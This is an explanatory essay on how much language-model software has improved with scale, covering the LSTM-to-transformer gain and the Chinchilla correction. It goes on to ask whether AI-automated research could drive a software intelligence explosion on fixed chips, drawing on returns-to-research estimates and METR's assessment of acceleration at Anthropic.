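Before the transformer, most leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a design from the 1990s. An LSTM reads one token at a time and keeps a list of numbers as its memory. At each token, it multiplies every number by a factor between 0 and 1, then adds new information. The list doesn't grow with the text, so early details tend to fade. A transformer uses attention to compare each token directly with the earlier ones, and in training it can process all the tokens of a text at once.

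Gundlach's team trained both designs on the same collection of web pages. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million weights and the LSTMs had 1.6 to 20.5 million, while current models have billions. The final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips, released in 2017. For each design, the team separately tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. They then fitted a scaling law to the best results at each level of training compute.

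The error above the floor fell in proportion to 1/C^0.093 for the transformers and 1/C^0.067 for the LSTMs, where C is training compute. At these rates, halving that error takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a transformer and about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM.

### The gain as a power of compute

On a graph with logarithmic scales, each of these scaling laws is a straight line, and the exponent is its slope. A scale-invariant improvement moves the line without changing its slope, so it is worth the same multiple at every amount of compute. A scale-dependent improvement can make the line steeper. Call the old method's exponent a and the new one's b. To divide the error above the floor by r,

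- the old method needs r^(1/a) times as much compute
- the new method needs r^(1/b) times as much

The compute-equivalent gain therefore grows by a factor of r^(1/a − 1/b). In terms of C, the compute that the new method uses, this becomes

gain = k × C^(b/a − 1)

where k is a constant. If the exponents are equal, the power is zero and the gain never changes. For the LSTM and the transformer, the power is 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39.

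Gundlach's team reports the gain at two levels of error. At 3.4 above the floor, the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and at 2.5 it needs 29 times as much. Reducing the error from 3.4 to 2.5, a factor of 1.36, takes 27 times more compute with a transformer and 98 times more with an LSTM. The formula therefore predicts that the gain will grow by a factor of 98/27, or 3.6, from 7.9 to about 28. The second point extrapolates a little beyond the data, because the largest LSTM run used roughly 10^17 operations and the fitted law implies that an LSTM would need about 8 × 10^17 to reach the lower error.

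Merge sort's advantage grows faster with scale than the transformer's. Going from a thousand items to a million multiplies merge sort's steps by about 2,000 and its advantage by 500. Multiplying a transformer's training compute by 2,000 would multiply its advantage over an LSTM by about 19. But if the same law held throughout, the million-fold growth in training compute between 2014 and 2023 was enough to multiply that advantage by about 200.

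The parallel is limited because the two formulas rest on different kinds of evidence. Mathematicians can prove how many comparisons merge sort needs for a list of any length. The exponents 0.093 and 0.067 come from fitting curves to small training runs, and nobody has proved that the lines stay straight at larger scales. The slopes also depend on the training text. In DeepMind's 2022 study, which used different text and a different tokenizer, the exponent for transformers was 0.154.

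### Many small changes, little total gain

Researchers have also made many smaller changes to language models. Gundlach's team measured several of them with ablation experiments, which remove or replace one part of a system to see how much worse it gets. The team compared the compute a transformer with 3.6 million weights needed to reach the same error with and without each change.

| Change | Gain |
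|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's main calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Adjusting the weights with AdamW instead of simple gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding, a newer way of marking each token's position | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer activation function | 1.17 |
| A different schedule for the learning rate | under 1.05 |

Multiplying such figures exaggerates the total, because the parts of each design work best together. When the team returned four components of a modern transformer to roughly their 2017 form, the loss was 1.33-fold, not the 3.55-fold expected from the separate results. Multiplying the separate gains from an LSTM to a modern transformer gives 21.7-fold, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

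These changes also had little effect on the slope. The 2017-style transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093, and replacing AdamW with simple gradient descent made little difference. Within the range tested, these improvements therefore look scale-invariant.

### The Chinchilla correction

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that the model should grow much faster than the text as compute increases. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow at the same rate, and demonstrated it with a model called Chinchilla. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts that Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion. The two used the same compute in training, but Chinchilla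 learned from four times as much text.

How much compute the older rule wastes depends on the scale. With ten times as much compute, Kaplan's rule makes the model 5.4 times larger and the training text 1.9 times longer, whereas Hoffmann's makes each about 3.2 times larger. With a thousand times as much, Kaplan's rule makes the model about 155 times larger and the text about 6.5 times longer, while Hoffmann's makes each about 32 times larger.

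Gundlach's team derived a formula for the compute that the correction saves, taking Hoffmann's scaling law as true. It gives these values:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from the correction |
|---|---|
| 10^17 | 1.5 |
| 10^19 | 1.0 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.7 |
| 10^24 | 18 |

The improvement from the correction thus depends on scale, but not through a simple change of slope, since the gain first shrinks almost to nothing and then grows. The figures also assume that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, and for many models nobody outside the companies knows whether they did.

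Hoffmann's rule may need correcting in turn, because it assumes an unlimited supply of new text. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models of 14 million to 600 million weights on limited text, which they repeated or paraphrased. They found that the standard split is no longer the best in most practical situations. Companies also often train smaller models on far more text than the rule recommends, because smaller models cost less to run.

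### Where a 3,360-fold gain comes from

Gundlach's team combined these results to estimate how much more efficient training became between 2012 and 2023. They extended the fitted lines to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023, and got a total gain of 3,360-fold. The next table also gives each part of the gain in doublings, so that the parts can be added instead of multiplied.

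| Source | Gain | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 8.5 |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 1.4 |

The gains in the first two rows depend on scale and account for 88% of the doublings. "Everything else" consists of the 1.33-fold gain from the smaller changes and a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts layers, a figure the team took from other papers. The largest models of 2023 used far more than 1.3 × 10^22 operations, so the same formulas would give an even larger total for them.

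The total works out to 2.1-fold a year. It is smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate in the previous section by a factor of 6.5. The gap could come from better data, changes the team didn't test, or errors in the fitted slopes. For a training run of 10^16 operations, the reconstructed gain is about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that ten years of Moore's law would give. As in the survey of textbook algorithms, whether software or hardware improved faster depends on the size of the problem.

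The total has also changed between versions of the paper. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes an earlier figure of 6,930-fold for the same period, about twice the current one. The scale-invariant part was also 2.6-fold in the earlier version, so the revision changed only the part that relies on extrapolation.

### Fast progress or none, depending on the baseline

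Byrnes gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose developers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then change only the amount of compute until 2025. Suppose also that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at the 2025 scale than at the 2018 scale. Anyone who compares each year's model with an LSTM will measure an extra tenfold gain over those seven years, or about 39% a year, even though nobody improved the algorithm after 2018.

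The same thing would happen in sorting. If a company's lists grew from a thousand items to a million, merge sort's advantage over the N^2 method would rise from 100-fold to 50,000-fold. The merge sort program itself would be unchanged, so it would sort a given list no faster than it did the year before.

Gundlach's team calls this reference dependence and illustrates it with an example from its own fits. The example is a series of transformers with mixture-of-experts layers, each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of two, or 0% growth, when measured against ordinary transformers.

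A yearly rate of software progress therefore means little without a stated baseline. A high rate measured against a 2012 method doesn't show that this year's method is better than last year's. It also doesn't show what a developer would gain by adopting new methods without buying more compute.

### Gains that wait for hardware

A steeper scaling law is worth little to somebody who can't afford large training runs. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses the earlier version of the MIT results to compare gains from 2017 to 2025. The gain was about 21,400-fold at the compute levels developers actually reached, but would have been 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10^18 operations. Companies with large budgets have thus gained far more from the transformer than university groups have, even though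 both can copy it for free.

Some improvements are also hard to discover at a small scale. In the Chinchilla table, the gain is close to 1 at 10^19 operations, so experiments of that size would have given little evidence that Kaplan's rule was wasteful. Byrnes suggests that the mistake lasted until 2022 partly because it made little difference before training runs became huge, and partly because finding it meant training many large models.

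The transformer was easier to recognise because the two fitted lines, extended downwards, cross at about 10^13 operations, which a current chip can perform in about a hundredth of a second. This crossover, the equivalent of the crossover size in sorting, is far below the scale of experiments that researchers could already run in 2017. But a method with a crossover at 10^24 operations would look like a failure in every test researchers could afford. Forethought argues that larger experiments make scale-dependent methods easier to notice, because even a clumsy version would beat a carefully tuned older method by a wide margin.

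Small experiments can also mislead in the other direction, since some ideas work only in small models. According to one paper that Forethought cites, filtering the training text helps small runs, but with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

These findings support half of Hanson's explanation for why algorithms and hardware seem to improve together: better hardware makes certain algorithms worth using. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which accepts the evidence for scale dependence, suggests that researchers found methods suited to large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If compute had been fixed, researchers would have had a reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as some university groups do now. We can't tell how many such methods exist from a period when compute grew rapidly.

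### Can small models support such a large extrapolation?

The largest LSTM run used about 10^17 operations, but the 3,360-fold figure applies to 1.3 × 10^22. Reaching that scale requires extending the LSTM line by about five orders of magnitude, so a small inaccuracy in its slope would greatly change the result. Gundlach's team tested this by making the difference between the two slopes 25% larger or smaller. With the LSTM's error held at its measured value for 10^16 operations, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Without that restriction, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold, but this range is less informative because it also changes the errors at scales where the team had measurements. In all these cases, the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the total.

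The predicted gain is already high at modest scales. The team estimates the transformer's advantage at about 77-fold for the compute available in 2017. An earlier study estimated a 20- to 50-fold advantage at around 10^19 operations. The scaling-law fit in the previous section gave about 7-fold, with a wide margin of error.

Small models have misled researchers about slopes before. Later studies traced Kaplan's mistaken rule partly to the small size of his models, how he counted weights, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of each training run. However, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reproduced several important scaling results using transformers with just two layers and texts of 100 tokens. This makes tiny transformers more credible as evidence, but it doesn't show whether an LSTM's line stays straight up to 10^22 operations.

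The LSTM may also have been weaker than it needed to be. The team used a single layer and followed a well-regarded 2017 recipe that traced errors back through only 32 tokens during training. In the team's tests, two layers did worse than one at every size, and removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reduced one model's error from 6.5 to 5.9. But researchers have published little on how to scale LSTMs, whereas they spent years learning how to scale transformers, so better settings might narrow the gap or change the slope. However, the texts were only 128 tokens long, which may have favoured the LSTM because attention had little chance to use distant information.

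xLSTM, a modern relative of the LSTM, scales very well. Like the LSTM, it carries a fixed-size memory from token to token. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared it with transformers similar to Meta's Llama 2, using 672 training runs of up to 8.5 × 10^22 operations. xLSTM reached a lower error for the same compute across the whole range. Some of these researchers develop xLSTM, so an independent test would be useful. The result suggests that a fixed-size memory need not cause poor scaling, and that researchers could have obtained much of the transformer's benefit by improving LSTMs. This is consistent with the historical comparison, which concerns LSTMs from before the transformer.

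### Better data and reasoning training

The 3,360-fold total leaves out post-training and better training data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a factor of up to three plausible for better data. Epoch AI points out that models improved considerably in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent algorithms.

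Reasoning training may depend on scale. A model learns from practice problems only if it sometimes solves them, because otherwise there is no success to reward. Forethought therefore thinks this kind of training probably works poorly below a certain size and improves with compute. Nobody has published a curve for it like the one for transformers and LSTMs, and measuring one would be hard because the result also depends on all the earlier stages of training.

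### Checks made in 2026

No one appears to have repeated the comparison of LSTMs and transformers at a much larger scale. Earlier evidence on whether a network's design changes the slope of its scaling law is mixed. A 2021 study of speech models also found a steeper slope for transformers than for LSTMs, but studies from 2017 and 2022 found that changing the design hardly affected it.

Gundlach made a partial check himself in *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, using a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a set level of error as fast as they can on eight Nvidia H100s. Gundlach combined the records with what is known about GPT-2 and found that the number of operations required had fallen by a factor of 1.61 a year since 2019. The earlier version of the MIT paper implied almost the same rate, 1.58, for runs of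 10^18 operations.

The match is weaker than it looks, because the 1.58 figure covers 2012 to 2023 and includes the switch to transformers. For 2019 to 2023, which both sources cover, the paper's experiments predict a total gain of 2.85-fold, while the speedrun implies 6.77-fold. Gundlach suspects both that some contest entries exploit features of the test and that the paper missed some innovations. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* supports the second explanation, since it reports a 3.7-fold gain from model designs, while the MIT team got only 1.33-fold from the four components it tested together.

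None of the speedrun's improvements depended strongly on scale. They saved slightly more compute in a model with 124 million weights than in one with 1.5 billion. Gundlach acknowledges that his paper selected changes that became historically important, which favours methods that kept working as models grew.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), a statistical comparison of released models, also found modest progress in shared methods. These methods had improved compute efficiency by a factor of 7.5, while the compute used for the leading models had grown nearly 5,000-fold. Because nearly all recent language models are transformers, the comparison would miss the transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs. The study found that developers' own techniques could change the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of up to 61, so published methods account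 for only part of the total progress.

Mixture-of-experts layers may be another improvement that grows with scale. Gundlach's team treated their gain as a constant factor of two, but Forethought cites two studies in which it grows with compute. The estimated gain is 7-fold at 10^22 operations in one study and 20-fold at 10^20 in the other. The estimates differ, but if the gain does grow with compute, the scale-dependent share of past progress is higher than 88%.

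Researchers are also looking for new designs with steeper scaling laws. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) tests networks that reuse layers or add them during training. One variant was about 1.34 times as efficient as a standard transformer near 10^20 operations, and the designs that add layers saved more time in larger runs. That gain is small compared with the transformer's over the LSTM, but the transformer's advantage was only 7.9-fold at the smallest scale reported above.

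## Could software keep AI advancing without better or more chips?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that an "ultraintelligent machine" would design better machines than people can, setting off an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later stressed that this process might need very little from the outside world. A new chip factory takes four years or more to build, but an AI that understood its own program could rewrite it and run the new version the same day, on the chips it already had. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines the modern form of the idea, in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating pace while the stock of chips stays the same.

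A program that rewrites itself won't necessarily keep improving. A compiler can compile its own source code to produce a faster version of itself, but that version applies the same optimizations, so compiling again gains nothing. Good's argument depends on an AI that keeps finding new improvements, quickly enough to make up for the easy ones running out.

### Would each AI design a weaker successor?

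Ramez Naam objects, on grounds of computational complexity, that designing a mind gets harder faster than the designers get better. If doubling intelligence takes four times the work, as in an N^2 problem, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it can design a successor only about 70% as intelligent as itself.

That calculation is inconsistent because it assumes the team can do only enough work to build a mind as intelligent as itself, although it has just built one twice as intelligent. A later post by Naam, which Gwern quotes, starts with a designer of intelligence 1 that can build a mind of intelligence 2. If every designer has the same amount of time, then under the N^2 rule a designer of intelligence x can build a mind of intelligence 2√x. Successive generations have intelligences of 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, and level off at 4. If the difficulty grows as the cube of intelligence,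 they level off at 2.83. Naam concludes that almost any difficulty that grows faster than intelligence prevents a runaway.

The levelling off happens because the model gives each designer the same amount of time and makes it start from scratch. Gwern points out that an AI can always produce its equal by copying its own files. It could then spend its time improving the copy. Gwern adds that the same model can also be interpreted to mean that each step up in intelligence takes more computation than the last.

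### Gwern's reply, premise by premise

Naam's objection is part of a wider argument that complexity theory limits how much better than people an AI could be. Gwern breaks this argument into premises and disputes them.

The argument begins with the claim that the problems an intelligent agent must solve are mostly of the hardest kinds, such as 3-SAT and the travelling salesman problem. Gwern answers that the proofs of hardness concern exact answers in the worst case, while an agent usually needs a good answer to a typical case. By 2007, programmers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. People can also change the problem, for example by painting lines on a warehouse floor so that a robot needs less visual skill. Gwern adds that some claims of hardness rest on unproved conjectures, such as P ≠ NP. P ≠ NP is still open, but the Exponential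 Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about 3-SAT, turned out to be false in October 2026.

The next premise is that such problems are solvable only when they are small. Gwern disputes this by citing planning problems that researchers translate into satisfiability problems. One solver handled a benchmark case with 417,476 variables and 92.9 million clauses.

Gwern disputes the next claim, that the best agent can handle only slightly larger problems than its rivals. He argues that complexity theory leaves out constant factors, and that careful programming and specialised chips can make a program orders of magnitude faster. An agent can also use more machines. How much the extra speed helps depends on the problem. A thousandfold speedup lets a program whose running time grows as N^2 handle inputs about 32 times as large, but if the time grows as 2^N, the program can handle only about ten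 more items. The claim is therefore right for problems that take exponential time on the cases that matter.

The last two premises are that a slightly better solution brings only a slightly larger reward, and that small rewards have small long-term effects. Gwern's best counterexample is chess. In 2016 the engine Komodo had a rating of about 3,358, against a peak of 2,882 for Magnus Carlsen, which gives it an expected score of about 94% in a single game. Its chance of winning a five-game match would be about 99.8%. Advantages also compound, as an extra 1% a year does for an investor, and people can run many copies of an AI. Diminishing returns can still add up to large effects. Human brains have about 113 times as many neurons as cat brains, and although each added neuron probably contributed less than the one before, people have remade much of the planet.

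Gwern's reply refutes the claim that complexity theory rules out powerful AI, but it doesn't establish how fast an AI could improve itself. The chess example shows how much an agent gains from being somewhat better than its rivals, but not how quickly it could get better. An AI can't buy more machines if the stock of chips is fixed, and a programmer can remove a given inefficiency only once. Diminishing returns therefore remain an objection, though only measurement can show whether they are strong enough to matter.

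### Returns to software research

Economic models of a software intelligence explosion measure diminishing returns with a single number, r, which is how many times software doubles each time the total software research effort so far doubles. In the simplest version, software has doubled when the same chips can run twice as many equally good AI researchers. This gives "twice as good" a definite meaning, which Naam's N did not.

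Suppose AI systems do all the research, and count the effort so far as 1 unit.

- If r = 2, software doubles whenever total effort grows 1.41-fold. The first doubling takes 0.41 units of new work (from 1 to 1.41) and the second takes 0.59 (from 1.41 to 2), which is 1.41 times as much. But twice as many researchers are now doing it, so it takes 1.41/2, or 0.71, times as long.
- If r = 0.5, software doubles only when total effort quadruples. The first doubling takes 3 units (from 1 to 4) and the second takes 12 (from 4 to 16). Four times the work with twice the researchers takes twice as long.

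In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. At r = 1, the extra researchers offset the extra work, and the pace stays constant. The table shows how long ten doublings, or a 1,000-fold improvement, would take if the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 512 years |
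| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 8.5 months | 12 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 4.8 months | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 3 months | 1.7 years |

Progress just above the threshold differs less from progress just below it than the word "explosion" suggests, at least over the first few doublings. Naam's N^2 rule, in which twice the intelligence takes four times the work, corresponds to r = 0.5. On that assumption, progress slows drastically but doesn't reach a ceiling.

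Taken literally, the bottom row implies that software becomes infinitely good after about 20 months, which is impossible. At some point r would have to fall, as it did in comparison sorting once merge sort had come within a few percent of the minimum number of comparisons. Nobody knows the corresponding minimum for AI.

The model also leaves out the initial jump in research effort. Eth and Davidson argue that soon after AI can do all the work of AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Even a low r would then allow a burst of progress. Suppose human researchers would have needed a year for the next doubling, and AI suddenly supplies 100 times as much effort. If that effort is also 100 times as useful, the doubling takes under four days. If r = 0.5, the next takes about a week and the one after that two weeks. Software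 improves roughly 100-fold within about a year, by which time the pace is back to one doubling a year.

### Is r above 1?

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. If both grow steadily, r is the number of software doublings divided by the number of effort doublings. By this measure, Moore's law had an r of about 5, because transistor counts doubled about every two years and research effort about every ten. Ideas were getting harder to find throughout that period, so the fact that progress takes more and more effort does not by itself mean that r is below 1. However, even when a chip helps to design its successor, a fab still needs time to make the new chip.

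Eth and Davidson conclude that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts r above 1. They use evidence from several fields and estimate effort from the number of human researchers. In image recognition, for example, a leading system in 2017 needed one eighteenth as much computing to run as a system with the same results needed in 2012, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. This kind of efficiency matters most for the feedback loop because it determines how many AI researchers can run on a given number of chips.

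The answer is sensitive to the rate of software progress, and estimates of that rate for language models differ widely. The next table shows the values of r implied by three of the rates given earlier, assuming research effort has doubled every year.

| Estimate of software progress | Gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han's small experiment | 1.57 | 0.65 |
| Fitted scaling law, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 1.6 |
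| Ho's best guess | 10 | 3.3 |

If effort grew by only 50% a year, each r would be 1.7 times as large, and even the first would exceed 1. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten.

Formal estimates are similarly uncertain. According to a summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they give a substantial probability that r is above 1 in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models, but their ranges include values both above and below 1. Research effort is also hard to measure, because counting papers in a field misses ideas from other fields and what academic work contributed to the companies. The evidence therefore leans towards an r above 1, but not conclusively.

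All these estimates come from a period when researchers had more chips every year. If some of the progress came from the extra chips, the same researchers would have achieved less with a fixed supply.

### Experiments need chips

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use computing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, represents this with a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

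software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With ten times the labour and the same chips, progress is 3.5 times as fast, and with a hundred times the labour it is 12.6 times as fast. Holding chips fixed also raises the threshold for an explosion. When software doubles the number of AI researchers, useful effort grows only 1.46 times (2^0.55), so r must exceed about 1.8 (1/0.55) for each doubling to take less time than the last. Of the values in the table above, only the one based on Ho's guess is still high enough.

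The exponents are a modelling choice, and a shortage of chips could limit progress more than they imply. In this formula, extra labour always helps, however few chips there are. But if every idea needs a test of a fixed size and the chips are already busy, more researchers would only add to the ideas waiting to be tested. The AI researchers would also run on those chips, leaving fewer for experiments.

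Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the computing experiments need. If each doubling of software also halves the computing needed per experiment, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. Both factors in the formula then double, and the threshold returns to 1. AI researchers might also choose better experiments or abandon failing ones sooner.

The strength of this reply depends on how large the tests must be. A developer who wants to match last year's model can experiment with less computing each year. But one who is trying to surpass the best current model has to check that an idea still works at that scale, and may use the computing saved to run larger tests. Barnett found that the computing used to develop published innovations had grown about 2.5-fold a year, but a strict cap on computing would have ruled out only about half of those he listed. So chip shortages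 would probably slow software research without stopping it.

Training time is another obstacle, since a new generation of models can take months to train. Better algorithms can shorten training, but a developer has to divide the gain between a better model and a shorter run. If algorithms became four times as efficient, a six-week run could replace a three-month one and still have twice the effective compute. If each run continued to take half as long as the last, all of them together would take less than six months. But repeating the same improvement would require another fourfold gain in efficiency each time, in half the time available for the previous one, which would be hard for any research programme to achieve.

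### Gains that need larger training runs

Past software progress may also overstate what is possible on fixed chips. Gundlach's team estimates that most of the gain in training efficiency they could explain came from changes that help more in larger runs. Their formulas give a 3,360-fold gain at the scale of 2023 but only about a 20-fold gain at 10^16 operations. Measured in doublings, the smaller gain is a little over a third of the larger one. If r shrank in proportion, a value of 1.6 would fall to about 0.6, well below the threshold.

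That adjustment is crude because it leaves out better data and post-training, and because researchers with fixed chips would have looked for methods that suit smaller runs. Some recent evidence suggests that AI can improve a great deal without larger runs. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some took far fewer. McCandlish attributes much of the recent improvement to algorithms, and expects AI-run research to speed up progress even if training runs hardly grow.

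Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief scientist, released more detailed figures on the same day. The Chinchilla study had earlier corrected his 2020 rule for dividing compute. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* compares Kaplan's new figures with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Pretraining error here measures how badly the base model predicts text.

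| Model | Pretraining error | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text but scored lower than o1 and o3, which had much more training in solving problems. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining error but scored 130, 133 and 140. Post-training uses chips too, but o1 probably took less than 20% more compute than GPT-4o, so most of its 15-point lead must have come from the new training method. Developers now generally use that method, so they cannot repeat the gain from switching to it.

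These figures count the operations used to train each model but exclude the experiments that led to it. They weaken the argument that progress needs ever larger training runs, but they provide little evidence about whether it needs ever more chips for research.

### Can a million AI researchers work at once?

Even with enough chips for every experiment, a larger workforce may not speed up research in proportion. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) compares research with ordinary production. A company that doubles its factories, workers and materials can at least double its output by duplicating what it already does, but two research teams that do the same work produce only one discovery.

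To avoid that, somebody has to divide the work into different parts and combine the results. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) explains that standard models put no limit on this. In these models, doubling the number of virtual researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are, so going from one billion to two billion helps as much as going from a thousand to two thousand. The r model above and the calculation in which 100 times the effort brings a doubling in under four days both rely on this assumption.

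Under Amdahl's law, adding researchers can speed up work only so much, because some steps must wait for earlier results. In AI research, a team might have to wait for a training run to end before deciding what to try next. The team can start several versions at once instead of waiting, but many will turn out to be useless.

AI has some ways around the limit. Running each researcher faster shortens the sequential steps as well as the parallel ones. Copies of a single model also start with the same knowledge, which makes it easier to hand over work, though it presumably makes them more likely to have the same ideas. Better technology can also make a large workforce easier to coordinate. Nobody has measured how fast the number of researchers who can usefully work together rises, but if it rises at least as fast as the research inputs, the usual conclusion about r still holds. If it rises more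 slowly, progress may slow down even with an r above 1.

Companies already run AI workforces on this scale. In September 2026, Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that more than 30,000 AI agents were working on research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. By Anthropic's own measurements, Claude led 26% of its research and development work, up from almost nothing at the start of the year, and collaborated on about 90%.

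### Anthropic's progress doubles in speed

The best evidence on whether AI has sped up AI research comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. It had data on unreleased models, training compute and spending on AI agents, and it interviewed about 15 key staff. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's main finding that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

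The public evidence comes mostly from the capability index. The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which amounts to about two years of progress in one at the earlier pace. An earlier estimate of 1.7, in the Haiku 5.5 model's documentation, left out the newest internal models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, also with a lot of uncertainty.

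Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR also sees weaknesses in its estimate. The index consists of tasks with easily checked answers, and AI may be improving unusually fast on those. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period. McCandlish broadly agrees with the findings but says in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI is helping.

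Individual researchers report much larger gains than the company as a whole. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considers the polls very weak evidence. Contributors also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, calculates that this implies each researcher's output has more than doubled, if the code is as good as it used to be. The company's research has not necessarily doubled in speed, because it also depends on compute.

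Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the overall doubling to the speedup in labour that would explain it:

1. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply the whole acceleration in effective compute. Where they used to provide half of the growth, they now have to improve three times as fast, and where they provided two thirds, 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for doubt about how much of the speedup is due to AI, Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3.
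2. If labour and experiments matter equally and the supply of compute for experiments keeps to its old trend, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speedup must keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's guess for the present is about 10.

This is close to the 12 that staff reported, but the agreement is weak evidence because METR distrusts the polls and Cotra's own figure is a rough guess. It does suggest how much the speed of the researchers and the speed of the research can differ. Cotra adds that hiring ten times as many people would not have had the same effect. A tenfold speedup in her sense is as if each researcher did ten days of work in one day, so the work doesn't have to be divided among more people.

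### Chips were growing too

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But training compute can contribute to progress even when it grows at a steady rate. Suppose it grows threefold every year while the yearly gain from software rises from threefold to 27-fold. Effective compute then grows 81-fold a year instead of ninefold, which is twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. Software accounts for all of the acceleration, but a quarter of the current growth on that scale still comes from additional training compute. Without growth in training compute, progress would have been slower, even with the same software gains.

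It would not necessarily have stayed the same either, because software research itself uses chips. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers have become faster has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, making labour four times as productive is enough by itself to multiply the pace of software progress by 2.1. If research compute has also doubled relative to its old trend, labour needs to be only about 2.3 times as productive for the same result. Tadepalli estimates that counting such an increase brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, compared with METR's 80%.

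Anthropic's accounts only partly support this explanation. Its spending on training, research and its own use of its models was about five times as high in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. But its total compute spending had already been growing about fourfold a year, and only growth beyond that trend can help explain an acceleration. The spending also includes the chips that run the AI agents, so it is partly the cost of the AI labour whose effect METR was trying to measure.

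According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Anthropic and OpenAI had also been increasing their computing power faster than the world as a whole. Not every developer can outpace the world total at the same time.

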